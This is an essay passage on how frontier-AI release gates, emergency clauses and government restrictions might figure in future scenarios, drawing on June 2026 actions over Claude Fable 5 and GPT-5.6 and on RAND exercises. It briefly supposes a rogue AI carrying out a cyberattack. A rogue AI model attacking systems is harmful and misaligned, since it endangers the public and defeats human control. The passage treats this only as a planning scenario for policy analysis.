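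### If gates exist by the time the story happens

Most scenarios are set in the future, so today's law may be the wrong standard for judging them. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, no American state had a frontier AI law in force. By December 2026 three had passed one. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a law firm's commentary, describes a draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which would have required independent verification of the largest developers. Some in the industry want stronger measures. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic was calling for an option to slow AI development in June. By November Amodei was proposing that the government be able to block a release.

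A disaster could bring a binding gate much sooner, since legislators often act only after an accident. Still, lawmakers have mostly avoided forbidding release until an official agrees, which is what a binding gate requires. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases, and neither House bill would make models wait for approval. In *AI 2027*, rivals of the leading company, OpenBrain, push for regulation to slow it down, but they are too late. A gate by 2028 seems possible, but it would need a law that nobody in Congress has yet introduced.

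A writer who wants a binding gate should therefore invent one for the story, with a statute, an agency and a test that the model has to pass. The emergency clause then becomes the interesting part. A clause like the one for medicines would force officials to publish their reasons. A weaker one might let them allow a release simply by missing a deadline. In the story, the legislature could also postpone the gate before it applies, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.

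People who want a release gate will find it easier to get a narrow, public emergency clause into a bill in a quiet year than to add one while hospitals are failing. They should read the bill's start date as closely as its safety standard.

### If alarm closes releases as easily as it opens them

The strongest recent evidence goes against this scenario. In June 2026, alarmed officials restricted models. A Commerce Department letter led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, credits *AI 2027* with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". The resemblance is loose, because the fictional White House takes seats on a committee, while the real one used an export rule. In both cases, though, officials improvised control with whatever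 legal tool they had.

Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) criticizes the June order on the grounds that the problem is the general rise in capabilities, which restricting one model doesn't solve. Spencer Fane objects that the government acted with no formal process and gave customers no notice. The second objection matters more here, because a government that can restrict a model without a formal process can also release one that way, as the Commerce Secretary did in a second letter that cleared Mythos 5 for selected institutions.

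Whether officials release a model or withhold it in a crisis probably depends on whether they see it as the threat or the remedy. In June they feared what attackers might do with Fable 5, and nobody urgently needed it to stop an attack. In the December scenario, an attack is already happening and the untested model looks like help. The choice could also depend on a guess about who is responsible. RAND's players would have treated a Chinese attack as a reason for confrontation, which makes a stronger American model attractive. If they had blamed a rogue AI, releasing another untested one would have looked much less wise. An early mistake about the culprit could therefore lead a government to release the wrong model or withhold a useful one.

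Restrictions on military use may loosen before those on public release. Breaking Defense reported that Eubank, a general at Army Cyber Command, said the command's biggest lesson was the need to determine "risk acceptance" for AI agents. The outlet took this to mean that the military might let agents make decisions now reserved for people if a cyberattack were fast and dangerous enough. The Pentagon's autonomous-weapons directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so the military could do this without waiving the directive's senior review.

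Scenarios that take account of what happened in June should give officials both impulses and have them argue about which applies, as RAND's players did. Observers should watch restrictions as well as releases, because they can learn from each restriction which official can lift it and whether that official has to give a reason.
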